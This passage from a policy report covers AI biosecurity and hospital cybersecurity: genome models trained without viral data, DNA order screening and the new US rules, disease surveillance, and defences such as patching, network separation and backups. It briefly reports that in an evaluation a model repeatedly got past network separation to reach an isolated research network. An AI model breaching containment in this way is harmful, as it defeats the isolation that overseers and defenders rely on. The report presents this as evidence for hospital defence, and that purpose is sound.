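Filtering is probably weaker here than in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, because many viral genomes are free to download, while good specialist text is expensive to assemble. GovAI concludes that excluding data slows or deters misuse but does not block it. Exclusion may still be worthwhile because it stops people who lack the skill to retrain a model.

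Black and colleagues warn that a model with little knowledge of viruses may be less useful for designing vaccines, particularly in an epidemic, when speed matters most. A vaccine laboratory can retrain the model too, but must then spend time and computing power restoring what the developer left out.

### What open design tools offer public health

Evo 2 is useful despite the missing viruses. According to BioNews, it predicted the effects of certain human mutations, including some in a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy. In August 2026, *Science* published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses could lead to new treatments for bacterial infections, but the result is also a reason for caution because it shows that AI can help design a complete virus.

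Open weights are useful for disease surveillance. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, looked for signs of antibiotic resistance in DNA from mixed samples, which can contain many organisms. They trained a small program to read Evo 2's internal activity, which users of a closed service usually cannot see, and did not need to retrain Evo 2 itself. Their best version scored 0.977 for detecting resistance and 0.833 for detecting signs that bacteria could cause disease, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The project came from a hackathon, a short research competition, so a public health agency would need to test the program on its own samples before relying on it.

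Researchers in poorer countries could benefit because they can download such a tool without paying for each use or sending samples' genetic data abroad. The smallest of Evo 2's three versions, with 1 billion weights, needs far less hardware than a leading language model. But a laboratory that cannot afford DNA sequencing, computers or trained staff would gain little from a published model.

### Screening DNA orders

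Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to make it. Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which gives those suppliers a chance to stop an attack. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous sequences, checks the customer, and fills, delays or rejects the order. This screening works the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or none, so it can reduce the risk from model weights that developers cannot withdraw after publishing them.

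Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that does not. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in asking the United States to make screening compulsory.

The US government issued new rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, until October 2027.

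Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but said some key terms remain vague and a determined buyer could exploit gaps in the rules. The largest gap is that the rules do not cover people without federal funding, including most people who fit the profile of a novice attacker. Esvelt hopes suppliers will apply the checks to all customers anyway. The rules also do not cover benchtop machines already in use, though they encourage manufacturers to buy these back. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to enforce much of this without enough dedicated money.

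Congress could extend DNA screening beyond federal grantees to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for suppliers. Suppliers would have to check both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading US companies already meet its standards. In November, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* was still urging Congress to extend screening beyond grantees.

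National rules also have limited reach, since about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty if the United States required foreign suppliers to screen orders as a condition of selling there. This requirement would work best for suppliers with many American customers.

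Screening software also needs updates, much as hospital software does. In October 2025 researchers reported that it could miss some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the designs would be harmful. The screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. Disclosure worked in this case, but it depended on a few companies acting quickly. As models design sequences that look less like known dangerous ones, screening by resemblance will probably become less reliable, and checks on customers will matter more.

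### Managed access and disease surveillance

Managed access would let vetted scientists use sensitive tools or data without making them public. A developer could publish a genome model that excludes viral data and let vaccine laboratories use a complete version under supervision. Black and colleagues took the same approach to their own work, leaving out some details of their method and offering their code only on request.

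This cannot protect viral genomes that are already in public databases. It could do more for new data, especially measurements of how genetic changes affect a virus's behaviour. As with trusted access for hacking models, somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and scientists in poorer countries might find it hardest to prove they do. The US policy of November deals with purchases of DNA and synthesis machines, so it does not create such a system.

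Surveillance helps once these barriers have failed. Agencies look for unusual patterns in hospital cases, laboratory results and environmental samples. An early warning gives hospitals time to prepare. The same data can also reveal where an outbreak came from. When dozens of people died in a Soviet city in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped the victims' locations and found a line running downwind from a military plant.

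AI tools for disease surveillance are less mature than DNA screening, and most agencies will need to trust them before they can act on a warning. But unlike controls on models or DNA, surveillance also detects natural outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, because people can alter organisms without ordering a complete sequence. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would save lives even if nobody used a model to cause an outbreak.

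## Protecting health systems when attackers have capable models

Hospitals also have to prepare for cyberattackers with capable models, whatever developers decide about their next releases. People who disagree about publication mostly accept this. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but expected many other companies to have similar models within a year. Uren, who thinks withholding cannot work, wants governments to plan for a world in which everyone has such a model on a desktop computer. Health-ISAC, which shares threat warnings among health organisations, expected these tools to spread worldwide by late 2026, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Scott Dresen, security chief of the Michigan hospital group Corewell Health, said his organisation is planning to withstand and recover from fast automated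 attacks as well as prevent them.

Researchers have run few controlled trials of hospital security measures, so most of the evidence comes from past attacks and simulated networks. That evidence shows which failures have hurt hospitals, but not how much each measure would reduce the risk.

### Inventory and faster repair

Help Net Security reported that in December the NCSC advised British organisations to install fixes within hours, not days. Past attacks support this advice, since WannaCry and October's wave of attempted attacks on PHP both came after fixes had been published.

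Hospitals find it harder than most organisations to update their systems. The computer scientist Rahul Gomes told Wisconsin Public Radio that a hospital, unlike a bank, cannot shut a system for an hour to update it (Hook, 2026, *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*). Jefferson Health, a large organisation in Philadelphia, is arranging same-day slots for updates with its clinical departments, but smaller hospitals may not be able to do the same.

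Suppose a small hospital has three technicians and receives 40 urgent fixes a month, each needing three hours to test, schedule and install (these figures are invented). The work takes 120 hours a month, about three quarters of one technician's time. If AI tools triple the number of fixes, it takes 360 hours, more than two technicians' full time. The hospital could plausibly install fixes the same day for systems that outsiders can reach, but advice to patch everything within hours would be useless to it. If only four of the original 40 fixes are for those exposed systems, they take 12 hours a month, or 36 after the increase.

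The hospital needs an inventory to know which four to fix first. In *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand's NCSC recommends listing every system, identifying which are reachable from the internet, and asking whether each needs to be. Each system a hospital takes off the internet is one fewer to patch urgently. Attackers also target the firewalls that protect the remaining systems, so those firewalls still need urgent fixes. Hospitals also need suppliers to list the components in their products, because otherwise staff cannot tell whether a flaw in PHP affects their booking system.

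### Separating devices that hospitals cannot patch

If a hospital cannot patch a scanner, it can restrict what the scanner communicates with. A firewall could let the scanner send images to the hospital's archive and block everything else, so an attacker who took over a receptionist's computer could not reach the scanner directly. The NCSC wants owners of internet-facing systems to replace or disconnect any they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that attackers may already be inside. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

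Separating networks may not be enough on its own to stop a capable model. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the separate research network every time, although a configuration error helped it and nobody was watching the alerts. In a hospital, separation is valuable largely because it gives staff time to notice an intruder.

### Strong sign-in and detection

Attackers who log in with stolen details may not need to exploit a software flaw, as the Change Healthcare attack showed. The NCSC recommends passkeys where possible. A passkey is a secret that stays on a person's phone or computer and works only with the genuine website, so staff cannot type it into a fake one. Where passkeys can't be used, it recommends a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app.

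Nurses share ward computers and log in many times a shift, so an extra login step could delay care. A hospital can require it first for remote access, email and administrators' accounts, where a stolen login does the most damage and a few seconds' delay matters less.

In Ireland, the attackers were inside the network for eight weeks, and recovery took months. The University of New Mexico, which began shutting down its computers within an hour of noticing an intrusion, planned to reopen its clinics the next day. The two attacks may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that early detection helps.

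Someone has to watch the alerts at night and at weekends. If an attack began at 6 pm on a Friday and took 15.4 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical Zero Energy run did, it would be over before 9:30 the next morning. Some criminals using ARTEX were much faster. Keeping one person on duty all week takes 168 hours, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Five people at a hypothetical $120,000 each would cost $600,000 a year. The hospital also has to decide in advance who can order a shutdown at 3 am.

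### Offline backups and care without computers

An attacker with an administrator's account may be able to delete every backup on the network, so a hospital needs at least one copy that the account cannot reach. Staff also have to practise restoring it. Copying back 40 terabytes of records and scans over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take at least 89 hours, even if every computer were already clean.

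In October the NCSC published guidance on recovering from highly disruptive attacks. It covers the immediate response, recovery to "minimum viable operations" and the longer rebuild, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). For a hospital, minimum operations might mean access to records of allergies, current medicines and blood results, with billing restored later.

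British hospitals will depend even more on backups if the government goes ahead with its plan to ban public bodies from paying ransoms. Ministers argue in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* that criminals will lose interest in targets that cannot pay. That may be true of gangs that want money, but not of attackers who want to cause disruption. A hospital without usable backups would also lose the last resort of paying for a decryption key, although this is a poor option, since Ireland's health service needed months to recover even with a key.

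While engineers restore the systems, staff have to treat patients on paper. A hospital can save a list of every patient's medicines and allergies to an isolated computer every few hours and print it when needed. It can also agree with its laboratory how to label samples by hand and who will phone through urgent results. The evidence that rehearsing these procedures saves lives is indirect. In past attacks, staff missed allergies and mixed up samples, mistakes that people can practise avoiding. But recovery can take weeks, so an hour's exercise would leave much of the response untested.

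### Using models to find and repair flaws

Hospitals write little of their own software, so their suppliers have the most to gain from models that find flaws. Epic had nearly 44% of the US market for hospitals' acute-care record software in 2025. It tested its own code with Mythos to see how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*.

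Anthropic's AI model Mythos found flaws that Epic had missed in MyChart, Epic's software for viewing health records. Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) reports that some configurations could have let outsiders read records without appearing in the access log. Epic's security chief did not specify whether an intruder could also have changed records. Christopher Rowland, who covered the story for The New York Times, gave the hypothetical example of a hacker deleting penicillin allergies from thousands of records without leaving a trace.

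Epic's chief executive said the company had paused hundreds of projects and that the security work would take about six more weeks. A day later a spokesperson said the development timetable had not changed since August, so the effect of the pause is unclear. Epic has not reported a break-in. Gomes pointed out that the few large suppliers hospitals rely on can afford the best models, but an attacker who gets into a shared platform can affect many hospitals.

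Smaller projects can get similar help. In April the security company AISLE (2026) announced that its AI tool had found 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free, open-source patient-record system used by more than 100,000 medical providers, many in poorer places. AISLE called all 38 critical, but only two had that official rating. OpenEMR's maintainers fixed all 38 and now use the tool to check new code before release. AISLE sells the tool, so the announcement is also advertising, but the completed fixes are better evidence of a benefit than the number of flaws found.

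Hospital staff can use a model to match suppliers' warnings against the inventory, sort alerts or look for mistakes in firewall settings. New Zealand's NCSC advises giving such a model only the access it needs, ideally on a test system, and checking its findings for false alarms. These precautions matter in a hospital because a careless scan could interrupt a device in use. In August the Coalition for Health AI, a US industry group, set up a work group to write practical guides on defending against advanced models and on using them (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*).

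### Access to restricted models

Health care was largely missing from the first access programmes. In spring 2026 Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, complained that Project Glasswing's partner list seemed to include no health organisations. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic included health care in its June expansion but did not name the new partners. They could be hospitals, software companies or device makers. Epic clearly had access to Mythos by September, but Hook does not say whether it came through Glasswing. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's October scheme both accept applications from security teams, but it is unclear how many hospitals or device makers have joined.

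A hospital can sometimes benefit from a capable model without having access to it. Since May, Anthropic has let Glasswing members share their findings with outsiders, according to *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* in Becker's Hospital Review. NHS England learned of flaws in its software through another organisation's access to a model, but it responded by closing its code.

Health-ISAC warned against widening access to Mythos too soon. It compared Mythos with Cobalt Strike, a program that defenders use to simulate attacks. Criminals have abused Cobalt Strike since its release in 2012, including against hospitals, and Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner made real progress against this abuse only in 2023. A hospital with weak sign-in security would be a poor place to keep a restricted model. Giving access to the companies that write health software and to security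 teams that serve many hospitals would probably protect more patients at less risk.

Those left out can use open models. A small maker of laboratory software could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines to search its code and draft fixes, without applying for access or showing its code to another company. However, a model that large needs several expensive chips, which is a serious obstacle. Renting the chips is easier but means sending the code to another company's machines. Maintainers of open-source software may also get help from Patch the Planet, which OpenAI announced in June with the security firm Trail of Bits.

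In its *EU action plan cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, published in July, the European Commission says it will work with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on a "blueprint" for how European organisations can get secure access to advanced models. The Commission says ENISA and its own research centre will also build a platform for testing AI security tools, including in simulated environments. Hospitals are among the intended users. The Commission planned the blueprint and testing environments for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association.

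A hospital could use the platform to try an AI tool without risking its live network. But the blueprint cannot guarantee access to American models, because the US government can cut off foreign users, as it did in June.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What it covers in health care | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US device-security law | New medical devices that can connect to the internet | In force since 2023 |
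| US HIPAA Security Rule | Electronic patient records | In force, with a stricter version forecast for July 2027 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Most hospitals with 50 or more staff, and many device makers | In force, through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Digital products that are not medical devices | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Some of hospitals' technology suppliers, in addition to health services that existing rules cover | Not yet law, with the Lords due to consider it on 7 December |

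The US device law requires manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for fixing flaws and a list of the software components inside each new device. It generally does not apply to devices already in use. If a hospital keeps its devices for 20 years and replaces them at a steady rate, fewer than a fifth of them would have gone through these checks by now.

The proposed HIPAA update would make hospitals encrypt data, scan for threats and plan how to restore systems within 72 hours, according to Axios' *Cyber crackdown could cost hospitals billions* (2026). The hospital in the backup example would miss that limit. The US health department has moved the update from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The department's autumn agenda still forecast the update for July 2027, according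 to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI*. Hospitals would then have about eight months to comply, until around March 2028. The existing rule stays in force until then, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. The NCSC estimates that open models should match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, before that deadline.

Suppliers also find the proposal vague. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that the proposal would require "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The association wants the department to refer to its own security practices for health care, but the department last updated the main ones in 2023, long before Mythos Preview.

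NIS2 requires European hospitals to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to keep backups. They must give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices and diagnostic tests, which have their own EU laws. It applies to health trackers and patient-record software that do not count as medical devices, and to the ordinary routers and office programs that hospitals buy. Its reporting duties now apply, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026), so manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Kimmich and John note that the foundations and other bodies that support open-source software face no penalties under the Act.

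Britain's rules already cover health services, a minister told Parliament, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Bill would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, with the same 24- and 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. These companies would also have to notify any customers an incident had probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A hospital could then disconnect from an infected supplier sooner.

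Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that a Lords committee found the Bill falls short on security standards and urged ministers to give regulators enough resources. In October the government said it would explore strengthening the Bill to protect hospitals and other services from AI-related risks.

### What a small hospital can afford

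The US health department estimates that the HIPAA update would cost $33 billion over five years, with $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. The first-year cost is less than 0.2% of the more than $5 trillion Americans spend on health care each year. But some hospitals already lose money, and HIPAA Journal expects small and rural providers to suffer most and many to divert money from patient care. More than 100 organisations, led by a group representing health technology executives, asked the government to withdraw the proposal. Penalties of $68,000 per violation would also take money from hospitals that need it for repairs.

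The UK Budget allocated £154 million to cyber defence for the whole country, including £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents. WannaCry alone cost the NHS an estimated £92 million.

"Patch faster" is therefore empty advice for many small hospitals if it means doing everything at once with the same staff. They can still begin with work that costs more time than money:

| Measure | What a small hospital could start with | What it may need to buy or share |
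|---|---|---|
| Inventory and repair | A list of internet-facing systems, with an owner for each | Automatic scanning of the whole network |
| Separation | Blocking old devices from email and the web | A specialist to redesign the network |
| Sign-in | A second proof of identity for remote staff and administrators | Badge readers for shared ward computers |
| Detection | A named person who can order a shutdown at any hour | Round-the-clock monitoring |
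| Backups | One offline copy and a timed test of restoring it | Clean spare machines |
| Care without computers | Saved medicine lists, paper forms and a short exercise | Extra staff to cover longer exercises |

The items in the third column need outside money or cooperation. If ten small hospitals could share one monitoring team, the annual cost of $600,000 in the earlier example would fall to $60,000 per hospital.
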